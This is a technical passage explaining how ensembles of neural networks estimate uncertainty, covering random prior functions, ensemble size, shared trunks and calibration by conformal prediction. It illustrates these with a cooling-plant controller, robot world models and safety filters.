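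Young also offers a statistical test of whether familiar data carry some information about the unknown. They do if the epistemic uncertainty falls significantly as more such data are collected. The test gave the right answer in all twenty trial runs, but it requires a known prior, which engineers with only logged data don't have.

### Random priors

If each member's random start comes from the prior and training keeps the member tied to that start, the members become samples from the correct Bayesian distribution. This is a good reply to the complaint that the spread has no Bayesian meaning, and Young accepts it. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove the result for linear models with normally distributed noise.

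Their procedure gives each member its own noisy copy of the outcomes and its own random draw w̃_m from the prior. With noise variance v, member m minimises

$$\sum_i\bigl(y_i+\varepsilon_{m,i}-x_i^{\top}w\bigr)^2+\frac{v}{\tau^2}\,\lVert w-\tilde w_m\rVert^2$$

where the ε terms are fresh random noise of variance v. The last term *anchors* the member to its draw. Ordinary weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls every member towards zero instead. In directions the data don't touch, it therefore removes the disagreement that anchoring preserves.

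In the example with one record at (1, 0), suppose τ = 1 and v = 0.25. The second weight stays at its random draw, so its variance across members is 1. The first weight settles between the noisy outcome and its random draw, and its variance across members is τ²v/(τ² + v) = 0.2, the correct Bayesian value. The spread is about 0.45 at the recorded input and √1.2, or 1.10, at (1, 1). An ordinary ensemble that fitted the record exactly would have no spread at (1, 0), because every member would fit the same measurement, including its noise.

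A second version leaves the weights free and adds a fixed random function to each member's output:

$$f_m(x)=g_m(x)+\beta\,p_m(x)$$

Here p_m is a *randomised prior function*, a network with fixed random weights, and β sets its scale. Training adjusts only g_m so that the sum fits the data. Near the data, g_m learns to cancel the random function, but training does not require it to do so far from them.

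The two versions are equivalent for linear models, but Osband and colleagues found that the added function worked much better in deep networks. They tested ensembles of 20 small networks on chains of N steps, with N up to 60. Only one of the 2^N possible sequences of moves earned the reward, and each move towards it carried a small penalty. Only the ensemble with added priors learned to solve long chains, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. Anchoring the weights gave little or no benefit over an ordinary ensemble. The researchers suggest that a penalty on a huge number of weights may control the output poorly, and that starting weights already have to be chosen to make training work.

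On a harder version of a standard task, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, only the ensemble with added priors scored above zero. An ordinary ensemble trained without any rewards may learn to predict zero everywhere, so its members agree and exploration stops. These programs followed one randomly chosen member at a time instead of using σ, but σ would also have been small once the members agreed.

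Lee and others had already observed in very wide networks that the spread of an ordinary ensemble doesn't correspond to any Bayesian posterior, and this remains true even at infinite width. The starting function has too little variance to match the way the network learns. He and colleagues supply the missing variance by adding an untrainable random function built from the network's own gradients, which adds negligible computation. They prove that in the limit of wide networks and many members, the corrected spread is never smaller than the ordinary one.

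Whether a larger spread helps depends on the data. A study by He and colleagues trained ensembles on the first 700,000 records of a 2008 flight-delay dataset and tested them on flights from later that year. The corrected ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the test data resembled the training data, and better as the two diverged. Corrected ensembles trained on handwritten digits were also far less confident than ordinary ones when given images of letters. On a larger image task, the two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference in how well their confidence tracked error.

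For a controller that has to stay within a temperature limit, wider margins on unfamiliar actions usually justify a small loss of accuracy on familiar ones. One way to choose β is in physical units. If an untried setting might plausibly make the water 3°F warmer or cooler than expected, β should make the random functions differ by about 3°F. A much smaller β makes the constraint check too lenient, and a much larger one forces the trained part to cancel a big random function before it can fit anything else.

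### How many members

A small ensemble measures its own spread poorly. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, show that for very wide networks the variance between M members follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. The relative sampling error of σ is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(M-1)}}$$

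The table shows the consequences when σ is calculated by dividing by M, as in the cooling example. The "true spread" is the value σ would have with infinitely many members.

| Members | Relative sampling error | Average σ, as a share of the true spread | Chance that σ is below half the true spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 84% | 13% |
| 10 | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| 20 | 16% | 96% | under 0.1% |

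The last column matters most for a constraint check. With five members, about one unfamiliar action in eight would get less than half the margin it should have, and a controller that optimizes its objective within the limit would tend to find such actions. Nearby actions share the same sampling error, so σ can be too small across an entire unfamiliar region, although a search over 100,000 candidates has fewer than 100,000 independent chances of finding such an error.

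Performance alone is a weaker reason to use a large ensemble. In the chain experiments of Osband and colleagues, adding members improved performance, but the benefit levelled off early. Five members may be enough to improve the mean prediction or guide exploration, where an error in σ reduces efficiency somewhat. If σ is a safety margin, ten is a more sensible minimum, and going from ten to twenty removes only about a third of the remaining sampling error. Adding members doesn't correct an unsuitable starting scale, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong spread.

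### Data order or resampling

Each member can train on all the records in a different order, as in the cooling controller, or on its own random sample of them. The usual sampling method, the *bootstrap*, draws as many records as the log contains but puts each one back before the next draw, so some records appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.

In the linear model, the spread away from the data comes entirely from the random starting weights. The order of the records adds nothing to it, because every training step stays within the span of the data whatever the order. In a real network, the order can also affect which of several solutions training reaches, but varying it does not replace random starting weights.

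The argument against the bootstrap is that each member loses more than a third of the distinct records. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) cites several studies in which resampling harmed deep ensembles, although it almost always helps simpler models that can't memorise their data. Losing that many records is a serious problem for a plant that produces only 10,000 a month.

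Resampling is meant to expose predictions that rest on very little evidence. If a condition occurs in only one record, on average almost four of ten members will train without it, and their predictions can differ from those of the other six. If all members train on the full log, they may instead agree because they have all fitted the noise in that record. Consecutive five-minute records are nearly identical, however, so leaving out single records changes little, and an engineer who resamples such a log should draw whole days instead.

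The 2018 experiments with added priors used a simpler scheme, in which each record had a 50% chance of entering each member's data. Adding separate noise to each member's outcomes, as in the anchoring formula, keeps every record available to every member but requires a rough idea of how noisy the measurements are. For the cooling example, full data in random order with random priors is a reasonable starting point, and noisy outcomes are worth adding if the sensors are poor. (Ensembles of value functions that learn from their own predictions raise the separate question of whether members should share training targets.)

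### Separate networks or a shared trunk

Members can also share their early layers, the *trunk*, and differ only in a small output *head*, which saves most of the computation. The 2016 program for Atari games worked this way, and Osband and colleagues used a shared trunk for their largest experiment, on the game Montezuma's Revenge.

The theoretical support for sharing a trunk is narrow. Zanger and colleagues show that heads on a common trunk are statistically independent if the network is infinitely wide, but they note that this requires the trunk not to learn new features during training. Real trunks do learn features, and all the heads receive the same ones. If the trunk has learned to discard the pump setting because it never varied in the log, no head can detect a change in that setting, so the heads cannot disagree about its effect.

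Separate networks can also lose the pump setting, but each has to lose it independently. They are the safer choice for a constraint check unless they are too large to run several times. A compromise is to give each head on a shared trunk its own random prior function that takes the raw inputs, so that the priors could still disagree about inputs the trunk ignores. The next section covers measurements of the harm that a shared trunk does.

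### How long to train

Training removes the effect of random initialization quickly in directions where the data vary a lot and slowly where they vary little. Suppose a linear model is trained on two records with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), so the second input varies only slightly. Under continuous gradient descent, the random part of the first weight shrinks as e^(−t) and that of the second as e^(−0.01t), where t is training time. At t = 100, the first has no noticeable random part left, but the second still has 37% of its own. By t = 1,000, both are practically gone.

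If the measurements contain no noise, that is correct, because the two records determine both weights. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the second weight has an uncertainty of 0.5/0.1 = 5, because the only evidence about it comes from an input of 0.1. The members will still agree on this weight after long training, because they have all fitted the same noisy measurement.

Stopping early therefore preserves some disagreement where the data are thin, while long training leaves it only where there are no data. But early stopping is a crude control because it makes the size of the spread depend on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on s, so a routine change to the training schedule can widen or narrow every safety margin. Random priors and noisy outcomes allow longer training without losing this disagreement. With either approach, engineers should keep the schedule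 fixed after choosing k, or choose k again whenever they change it.

### Computing cost

An ensemble of M separate networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as one network, although the members can train in parallel. The cooling controller evaluates 100,000 candidates with each of ten networks, or a million evaluations every five minutes, which is manageable for small networks with 62 inputs. A robot that has to act many times a second, or a controller built on a very large network, may not have enough computing power to run several separate networks.

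*Random network distillation* is a substitute that needs less computation. It trains one network to imitate a second network whose random weights never change. The trained network imitates well near the training data and poorly elsewhere, so the size of its error serves as the uncertainty estimate. Zanger and colleagues prove that, with infinitely wide networks, half the mean squared error over K outputs has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble with K + 1 members. One trained network with nine outputs could therefore replace a ten-member ensemble for estimating uncertainty, but the controller would still need a separate network for the prediction itself.

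The numerical evidence for this comes from a toy problem with ten training points, where the gap between the two measures shrank as the networks became wider. How well the two agree in networks of ordinary width that learn features is still unknown. The method also has the same problem of scale as an ordinary ensemble, because it reproduces that ensemble's variance, whatever the starting weights were.

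### Larger models that disagree less

A larger network may produce a smaller spread from the same data. Kirsch (2024) gave an early account of this effect in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. He grouped 24 trained image classifiers into smaller ensembles and treated each group's average as one member. With larger groups, the averages disagreed less, and their disagreement was worse at detecting images from a different data set. This is expected because averaging removes the differences that σ is supposed to measure.

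Kirsch then found that disagreement shrank similarly in ordinary ensembles of ten networks as their layers grew wider, although their accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changed. He suggested that a wide network averages over many smaller networks inside it. To support this, he extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide network and recovered most of the lost disagreement. But he selected the subnetworks to be as different as possible, so the result is weak evidence that averaging caused the shrinkage.

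In the experiment on digits, wider networks disagreed less about both familiar and unfamiliar images, but they were slightly better at telling the two apart. In a controller, a larger network might therefore still rank unfamiliar actions correctly while the fixed margin kσ becomes too small.

Dern and colleagues derive the shrinkage exactly for a simplified network in which the hidden features are random and only the last layer trains, starting from zero. With N records, D features and normally distributed features, the variance between members is

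$$\sigma^2(x)=r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{D-N-1}$$

Here r²(x) is the variance a Gaussian process would give at x, and ‖h‖ measures the complexity of the function an infinitely wide network would learn. With the same 12 records, increasing the number of features from 200 to 400 cuts σ by about 30%.

In this model the members scatter around the infinitely wide network, so σ measures how much a prediction would change if the network had more capacity. σ is proportional to Bayesian uncertainty only when the features are normally distributed. Dern and colleagues found that with a more realistic type of feature, the two could differ substantially, and the mismatch varied from one input to the next, so no choice of k can correct it.

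According to the formula for γ(x), whether infinitely wide networks disagree depends on their starting output. If they start from a random function, they keep part of it and their spread doesn't vanish. If they start from zero output, γ(x) is zero everywhere and they agree. This explains the apparent conflict between the results above and those of He and colleagues, whose infinitely wide networks still disagree. Kirsch's statement that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function therefore doesn't hold for every starting output. An engineer who enlarges the networks should check how the starting output changes with their size.

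The architecture can also suppress disagreement, as it does in graph neural networks. These networks process graphs such as road maps and molecules by repeatedly combining each node's information with that of its neighbours. The pipes and machines of a cooling plant could form such a graph. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five networks on eight data sets and found that the members barely disagreed.

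Vieira and colleagues compared the probability that an ensemble and a single network gave to the correct answers. In earlier work on images, ensembles had improved this probability by about 20%. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression, and ten members did no better than five. The gain in regression came mostly from a better mean prediction. When the researchers kept the ensemble's mean but took the variance from one randomly chosen member, the results were nearly the same on two of the three regression data sets they tested this way.

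The worst result came from predicting traffic speeds on a road network. The ensemble's point predictions were better than a constant guess, but it was so overconfident that its overall score was much worse than the constant guess's (2.39 against 1.37, where lower is better). A Gaussian process designed for graphs scored 0.98, and its uncertainty rose away from the measured roads, as it should. The ensemble's uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes peaked at the measured roads.

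The explanation resembles the linear derivation. All members fit the measured nodes, so their differences there are close to zero. Combining information from neighbours makes each member's predictions change slowly across the graph, so the differences between members must change slowly too. If the fit is exact, Vieira and colleagues prove that the variance summed over all nodes is at most

$$\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

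where ρ bounds how much, on average, a member's predictions vary between neighbouring nodes, 𝓔_min is the least variation that still fits the data, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the measured ones. Members have room to disagree only if their predictions can vary more than the data require or if parts of the graph are nearly cut off.

The networks had learned almost the same function, so different random starts do not guarantee different predictions. Their weights did differ, since averaging the weights of several members generally gave a worse network than any one of them. Vieira and colleagues conclude that the extra computation such ensembles need is hard to justify. They suggest that training several networks and keeping the one that does best on held-out data may give most of the benefit while running only one network. A controller that did this would have no σ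 for its constraint check and would need another source of uncertainty, such as a Gaussian process.

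## Measuring whether the spread matches the error, and correcting its scale

The size of σ depends partly on how the networks were trained, so an engineer has to compare it with real prediction errors before relying on it. The comparison should show whether predictions with a larger σ tend to have larger errors, and whether σ matches the size of those errors. An ensemble can rank its predictions by error well even when σ is far too large or too small.

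### Ranking and scale

*Rank correlation* measures how well σ orders predictions by error. The engineer ranks held-out predictions by σ and again by absolute error, then correlates the two sets of ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Even a perfect σ would score below 1, because a very uncertain prediction sometimes has a small error by chance.

One way to check the size of σ is to measure coverage, the fraction of outcomes that fall within a given number of σ of the mean. If the errors are normally distributed and σ is correct, about 68% of outcomes fall within one σ and 95% within two. Another measure is the *error-to-spread ratio*, the mean absolute error divided by the mean σ. Under the same conditions, it is √(2/π), or about 0.80.

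Multiplying every σ by three changes the coverage but not the rank correlation. Choosing among actions mainly requires a good ranking, because adjusting k can cancel a constant scale error in σ, and a badly chosen k wastes only some energy or exploration. In a constraint check, the size of σ determines how often the plant exceeds its limit. In the four-action example, action B was predicted to reach 44.6 ± 0.3°F, with about a one in eleven chance of exceeding 45°F. If the errors were three times as large as σ, that chance would be about one in three, but B would still pass the check and σ would still rank the four actions in the same order.

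### Choosing the test data

The test data should consist of whole episodes that the networks did not train on, because a random sample of single records would put near-copies of the training data into the test and exaggerate the amount of evidence. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a walking robot's learned simulator on 10,000 recorded steps but counted only 20 independent trajectories in them. For the cooling plant, the natural unit is at least a whole day, as with resampling.

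The test should also cover the same time horizon as the controller. The cooling networks predict 15 minutes ahead directly, so their errors should be measured at 15 minutes. Singh's results show that single-step tests can be badly misleading for a dynamics model that takes its own predictions as input.

Finally, the test needs to include actions that the controller would choose, since a search tends to find actions whose predictions are too favourable. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect on two simulated robots. They trained policies inside a learned model with no penalty for uncertainty and kept the five whose predicted returns were most exaggerated. They then replayed the states and actions from those policies' imagined runs in the true simulator and compared the results with the predictions.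 Their ensemble standard deviation included the predicted noise as well as the disagreement between means. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, its rank correlation with error was 0.82 on ordinary data from other policies but 0.61 on the exploited actions. For a hopping robot, it was 0.79 in both cases. The correlation can nearly vanish further from the data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), it was 0.68 near the task policy's data and 0.03 under random actions.

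Uncertainty estimates that are accurate on average can also be wrong in the states where a decision depends on them. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, studied game-playing networks that predict a distribution of returns for each action. He selected the states where the predictions implied the largest difference in risk between the two best actions, then restarted the game from each state 2,000 times per action to find the true distributions. Depending on the game and method, 40% to 95% of the largest predicted differences were wrong. In an artificial game with known risks, the same test confirmed at least 96% of the real differences. The networks were estimating randomness in the game rather than uncertainty about the model, so this is not direct evidence about σ. But averaging several networks and recalibrating the predictions did not solve the problem.

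Prasad's first version of the test contained an error that is easy to repeat. It copied the simulator's random number generator along with the simulator, so every restart produced the same future and there seemed to be no real risk.

Engineers can't reset a real cooling plant to an earlier state, but they can save μ and σ at each decision and compare them with the readings 15 minutes later. These records contain only actions that passed the constraint check, so they provide little information about the actions it rejected.

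### The walking robot

The Robotic World Model is a neural network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, so that a policy can learn to walk inside the simulation. It predicts 45 numbers, such as joint angles and body speed, 50 times a second, and uses its predictions as input to predict further ahead. A later version, RWM-U, has five predictors and subtracts the standard deviation of their predictions from the reward, to keep the policy away from states that the model predicts badly. Policies train on predicted runs of 100 steps, or two seconds.

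Singh tested the developers' released network. He also rebuilt the model and checked that its outputs and gradients matched the original's exactly. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between the released network's spread and its error was 0.90. The coverage of μ ± σ was 4.6%, when it should have been 68%.

| Steps ahead | Coverage of μ ± σ | Multiplier on σ needed for 68% coverage |
|---|---|---|
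| 1 | 16% | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 31 |
| 368 | 3.6% | 42 |

A single penalty weight can correct the spread only if it is too small by a constant factor, but here that factor grows from 6.6 to 31 during the run.

The correlation of 0.90 also somewhat overstates how well the spread tracks error. Errors grow as a simulation runs on, so any signal that grows with time will correlate with them, even a step count. The spread ranked errors better than the step count at every horizon from eight steps on. But when Singh compared only predictions from the same run and at the same depth, the correlation fell to 0.42. That figure is probably more relevant to a controller comparing plans of equal length.

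### Why the spread was too small

Part of the shortfall was already present after one step, before errors could build up. The mean squared error at that point was 174 times what the spread implied (95% interval 82 to 255). An error that all the members share, for instance because the network's structure cannot represent some part of the motion, adds nothing to the spread.

The five predictors are also small heads on one shared trunk, which holds 89% of each member's parameters and limits how their predictions can differ. To measure the effect of sharing, Singh trained five completely separate networks. At 100 steps, their error-to-spread ratio was 2.0 times better than that of the shared-trunk ensembles. But the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters, and when both kinds had the same capacity, the gain was too small for the available data to confirm. Sharing a trunk probably harms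 the spread, but a factor of two is small compared with the factor of 31.

The largest part of the growth came from how the released software runs the ensemble forward. At each step it averages the five predictions and feeds the average to every member as the next input. Suppose the members differ only in the drift they predict per step, with a standard deviation of 0.01. After 100 steps, the spread would be 1 if each member continued from its own predictions, but it is still 0.01 if they all restart from the average at every step. When Singh let each member of the released network follow its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. Five separate networks run this way reached 60%, although on only four trajectories.

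This is easy to check in any controller that, unlike the cooling one, plans with a dynamics model.

Singh found another fault in the noise variance that each predictor outputs, which RWM-U calculates but doesn't use in the penalty. The training loss is the squared error of a random sample from the predicted distribution. If the predicted mean is μ_m, the predicted variance is v_m and the true outcome is y, the expected loss is

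$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_m+\sqrt{v_m}\,\varepsilon-y)^2\bigr]=(\mu_m-y)^2+v_m$$

where ε is standard normal noise. This is smallest when v_m is zero, whatever the data, so training drives the variance towards zero. In the released network, the predicted noise was 1,827 times smaller than the error after one step. On artificial data with known noise, the same loss gave a value 22 times too small, while the usual likelihood loss recovered the right level. An engineer who plans to add the predicted noise to σ should therefore read the code for the loss first.

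### What rescaling repaired

Singh then fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine of the ten recorded episodes and tested the multipliers on the tenth. This brought the released network's one-sigma coverage to within ten points of 68% at every horizon. It did not correct the tails of the error distribution, which a constraint check mostly depends on. At 100 steps, two-sigma coverage was 84% instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a normal distribution.

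Nobody has recorded which data trained the released network, so it may have seen all ten episodes. Singh's own models allowed a stricter test because he could keep each episode out of training. When he pooled all the held-out episodes, the rescaled coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly on target. But the correction was often wrong for a particular stretch of walking. Coverage was within ten points of the target in only 72 of 180 combinations of multiplier, held-out data and horizon.

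These results come from one robot with one gait on flat ground, and from a single 200-second simulated dataset. Singh trained no policies in that study, so it doesn't show how the wrong scale affects them. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives some indication. Singh trained policies inside several simulators and then ran them in a separate physics model. In one simulator, the predictors disagreed more than those in the released network, and the usual penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking. The policy learned to end each imagined episode immediately, and the average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. That simulator had other design faults, so the size of the penalty may not fully explain the result.

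Disagreement was also a poor warning of error during a run, even after calibration. Singh reset the simulator to the true state whenever the disagreement was high, and the errors were larger than with the same number of resets on a fixed schedule.

### Setting the multiplier from held-out errors

Suppose the cooling engineers take one record at random from each of 20 held-out days on which the controller was running. For each record they divide the error in the predicted water temperature by its spread:

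$$z_i=\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A positive z means that the water was warmer than predicted. In order, the 20 invented values are

−2.6, −1.9, −1.5, −1.1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1, 4.6.

Only nine of the 20 values lie between −1 and 1, so one-sigma coverage is 45%. The simplest correction is to multiply every σ by 1.7, which puts 14 of the 20 (70%) within one corrected σ. If the engineers want the temperature to exceed μ + kσ no more than 10% of the time, the normal distribution gives a limit of 1.28 corrected spreads above μ, so k = 1.28 × 1.7, or about 2.2. But three of the 20 values (15%) exceed 2.2. As with the robot, the multiplier that fits the middle of the distribution does not fit the tail.

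*Conformal prediction* avoids the normal distribution by reading k directly from the ordered errors. For n held-out values and a target miss rate α,

$$k=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest of } z_1,\dots,z_n$$

With n = 20 and α = 0.1, this is the 19th smallest value, so k = 3.1. If the next day is like the other 20, its z is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 positions among them. It exceeds the 19th value only in the top two positions, so the probability of exceeding it is 2/21, or 9.5%.

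This correction changes which of the four actions the controller chooses. With k = 1, A, B and D passed and the controller chose B. With k = 3.1, only A passes, at 44.93°F, and it uses 15 kW more than B. For a 5% miss rate, the formula selects the largest value, k = 4.6. Even A then fails, at 45.38°F, and control returns to the old rules.

Halving the miss rate raised k from 3.1 to 4.6, whereas under the corrected normal distribution it would have risen only from 2.2 to 2.8. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that an uncertainty estimate such as σ need not scale properly with the target miss rate, so engineers should read off k again for each new target. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal prediction to rescale the disagreement with which it penalises uncertain values, but it applies a single global factor and gives no guarantee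 for each state.

Twenty days is a small sample, and the 10% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 20 days that the engineers might have drawn. For the set they have, there is about a 39% chance that the true coverage is below 90%, and a 7% chance that it is below 80%. Stricter targets need more data: a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 independent values, and a 1% rate requires at least 99, which takes more than three months at one value per day.

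The multiplier k also cannot correct a σ that leaves out measurement noise. If the readings have noise of 0.5°F, including it would require multiplying a σ of 0.14 by about 3.7, but a σ of 1.64 by only about 1.05. A single k would therefore be too small for familiar actions or too large for unfamiliar ones. It is better to add the noise variance to σ² before calibrating.

### When the correction changes the data

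The argument about the 21 positions requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, which means that their order carries no information. A heatwave or a recalibrated sensor breaks this condition. The correction itself can also break it, because with a new k the controller chooses different actions from those that produced the 20 errors.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) encountered this problem in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*. A *safety filter* lets an ordinary controller act until danger is near, then switches to a safe policy. Their ordinary controller, which could not avoid traffic, drove a simulated car past another vehicle on a highway. They trained five filters from different random starting weights. Each had a safe policy and a value function that predicted how far from a collision or the road's edge that policy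 would keep the car.

The calibration used 10,000 states, each from a separate run, to measure how much each value function overestimated safety. Conformal prediction turned these overestimates into a margin to subtract from the predicted value. A single filter took over when the corrected value of the next state was zero or less. The five-member ensemble did not calculate a standard deviation. It took over only when every member's corrected value for the next state was zero or less, and then followed the member with the highest corrected value.

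With a target miss rate of 6%, the results over 50 runs were as follows.

| Controller | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 46% |
| Worst single filter | 22% |
| Average of the five filters | 8% |
| Ensemble, choosing a member at every step | 4% |
| Best single filter | 2% |

The difference between 4% and 2% is one run, so the ensemble did about as well as its best member, and nobody had to know in advance which member that was. The filter with the most violations also had the largest margin, 2.37 compared with 0.87 for the best filter. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the large margin made this filter switch to the safe policy too early, in states that were far from danger and rare in the policy's training. A larger margin is safer only if the backup controller can handle the states where it takes over. Across all five filters, stricter targets did not steadily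 reduce violations.

Their remedy is to fix the margins first and then test the finished controller on fresh runs. This gives a guarantee about whole runs, because the test runs come from the controller that will be used. If two of 50 test runs ended in a violation, the engineers could be 95% confident that at least about 88% of future runs would be free of violations. The guarantee would no longer hold once the controller changed, which happens every day when the cooling ensemble retrains.

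### Adjusting the multiplier while the system runs

*Adaptive conformal inference* keeps correcting k during operation. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α in the formula for k with a working rate α_t, which changes after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\delta\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and δ is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 4.05% and widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points and narrows the next interval slightly. One miss therefore cancels 19 hits, and the working rate stays level when 5% of outcomes are misses.

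The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If the working rate falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide, no miss is possible, and the rate has to rise again. If it goes above one, the interval is empty and every outcome is a miss, so the rate has to fall. It can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, and this limits how far misses and hits can get out of balance. After T steps,

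$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\delta}{T\delta}$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 96/T, so the guarantee tightens slowly. A cooling plant that makes 288 decisions a day would need about 33 days before the formula ensured a miss rate within one percentage point of 5%. After one day, the formula still allows the miss rate to differ from 5% by 33 points.

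It also doesn't guarantee coverage at the next step. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls its guarantee weaker than the ordinary one because coverage holds only on average over the data stream. The misses could all come on the hottest afternoons, when the plant is closest to its limit. Six misses in a row push the working rate from 5% to below zero. No action can then pass the constraint check, which protects the system, but only after six wrong predictions.

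A miss doesn't always break the limit, however. If the prediction plus its margin is 44.3°F and the water reaches 44.6°F, the margin was too small, but the water is still below the 45°F limit. The method controls how often the margin is too small, but the number of violations also depends on how close to the limit the controller operates.

A larger step size δ follows changes faster but makes the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 to predict the volatility of share prices with a 90% target. Their method stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed miss rate failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. It worked much better when they divided each error by the predicted volatility than when they used the raw error. This is a reason to keep σ in the calculation even when its scale is wrong, as long as it still ranks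 the errors. The method assumes that each outcome is known before the next prediction, but the cooling plant's outcomes arrive three decisions late.

### A robot filter that learns from its own errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses adaptive conformal inference in a safety filter for robots with cameras. A learned model predicts a compressed description of the next scene. One step later, the filter compares the prediction with a description of what the cameras recorded. The recent errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter finds the least safe state within that radius. If even that state is safe enough, the robot continues its task. A fixed cap keeps states that make no physical sense out of the search. The target miss rate is 20% and the step is 0.05, so one miss lowers the working miss rate by four percentage points.

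The filter does not use ensemble spread, which can miss a change in the dynamics. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An ensemble's disagreement hardly changed there, so a filter based on it did not react and the car crashed. The observed prediction error rose at once. The car also crashed with the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), although that filter also adapts online. According to Cao and Bansal, it compares the value function with a target calculated from that same function. The two can therefore agree while both are wrong, so the correction has to come from measured outcomes.

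Cao and Bansal also tested four filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded successes and failures under each filter, for 480 runs in all. All the filters prevented many failures in familiar conditions. When camera images reached the model late, the new filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any other. When someone jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ensemble filter also did well, because the ensemble's disagreement was high for such an unusual movement. In a separate simulated task with deliberate model errors, the ensemble filter had the fewest failures but often stalled without finishing the task.

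Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety. They prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it is loose at the settings for the real arm. For a ten-second run, it ensures with a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 56% of the steps. The bound also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs, which it may not do once the filter starts to intervene. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for this filter than the theorem is.

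## Adding the spread to choose what to explore

For exploration, σ usually only needs to rank actions roughly correctly. The harder problems are that an informative action may be several steps away and that noise can be mistaken for something worth learning.

A controller can use an ensemble to explore in three main ways. It can add kσ to the predicted value of each action, follow one randomly chosen member for a while, or treat disagreement between dynamics models as a reward.

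### Adding a bonus to the predicted value

The first method comes from *bandit* problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. A good rule is to play the machine with the highest upper confidence bound, which is its average payout so far plus a margin that shrinks as the number of plays grows. A controller that reads dozens of sensors hardly ever sees the same state twice, so it can't count plays in this way. Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, replaced the count with the spread of an ensemble of value functions. Their algorithm has four steps:

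1. Start M value functions from different random weights.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest μ + kσ.
3. Store the state, action, reward and next state.
4. At regular intervals, draw a random batch of stored records and train every member m on it, with the target r + γ max Q_m(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′.

Chen and colleagues used ten output heads on a shared trunk and set k to 0.1. On 49 Atari games, they compared the algorithm with a single network, the 2016 program that follows one head per episode, and a majority vote of the ten heads without the bonus. The bonus gave the best score in 30 games. The vote beat the single network and the 2016 program in most games, so part of the gain came from combining ten predictions. In the five games with rare rewards, where exploration should matter most, the bonus and the vote each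 scored highest in two.

Most algorithms with optimal guarantees rely on counts, but *Quantile of Means* (2026) proves optimal bounds for an ensemble method that needs neither counts nor an explicit bonus. The proof covers finite-horizon problems and doesn't establish which k to use with neural networks. If ten networks require too much compute, *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) proposes estimating the ensemble's uncertainty with a single model.

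### Following one member for a whole episode

The 2016 program, bootstrapped DQN (deep Q-network), randomly draws one member to choose every action in an episode. It stores records and trains the members much as in steps 3 and 4, except that a random mask on each record can limit which members train on it. The mask made little difference on the Atari games, so Osband and colleagues trained every member on every record.

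The method approximates *Thompson sampling*, a rule from 1933 that chooses each option with the probability that it is best. If two of ten members predict that an unusual strategy is best, the program tries that strategy in about a fifth of its episodes. Exploration fades as more data make the members' predictions agree, and the method doesn't require choosing a value for k.

### A chain of seven states

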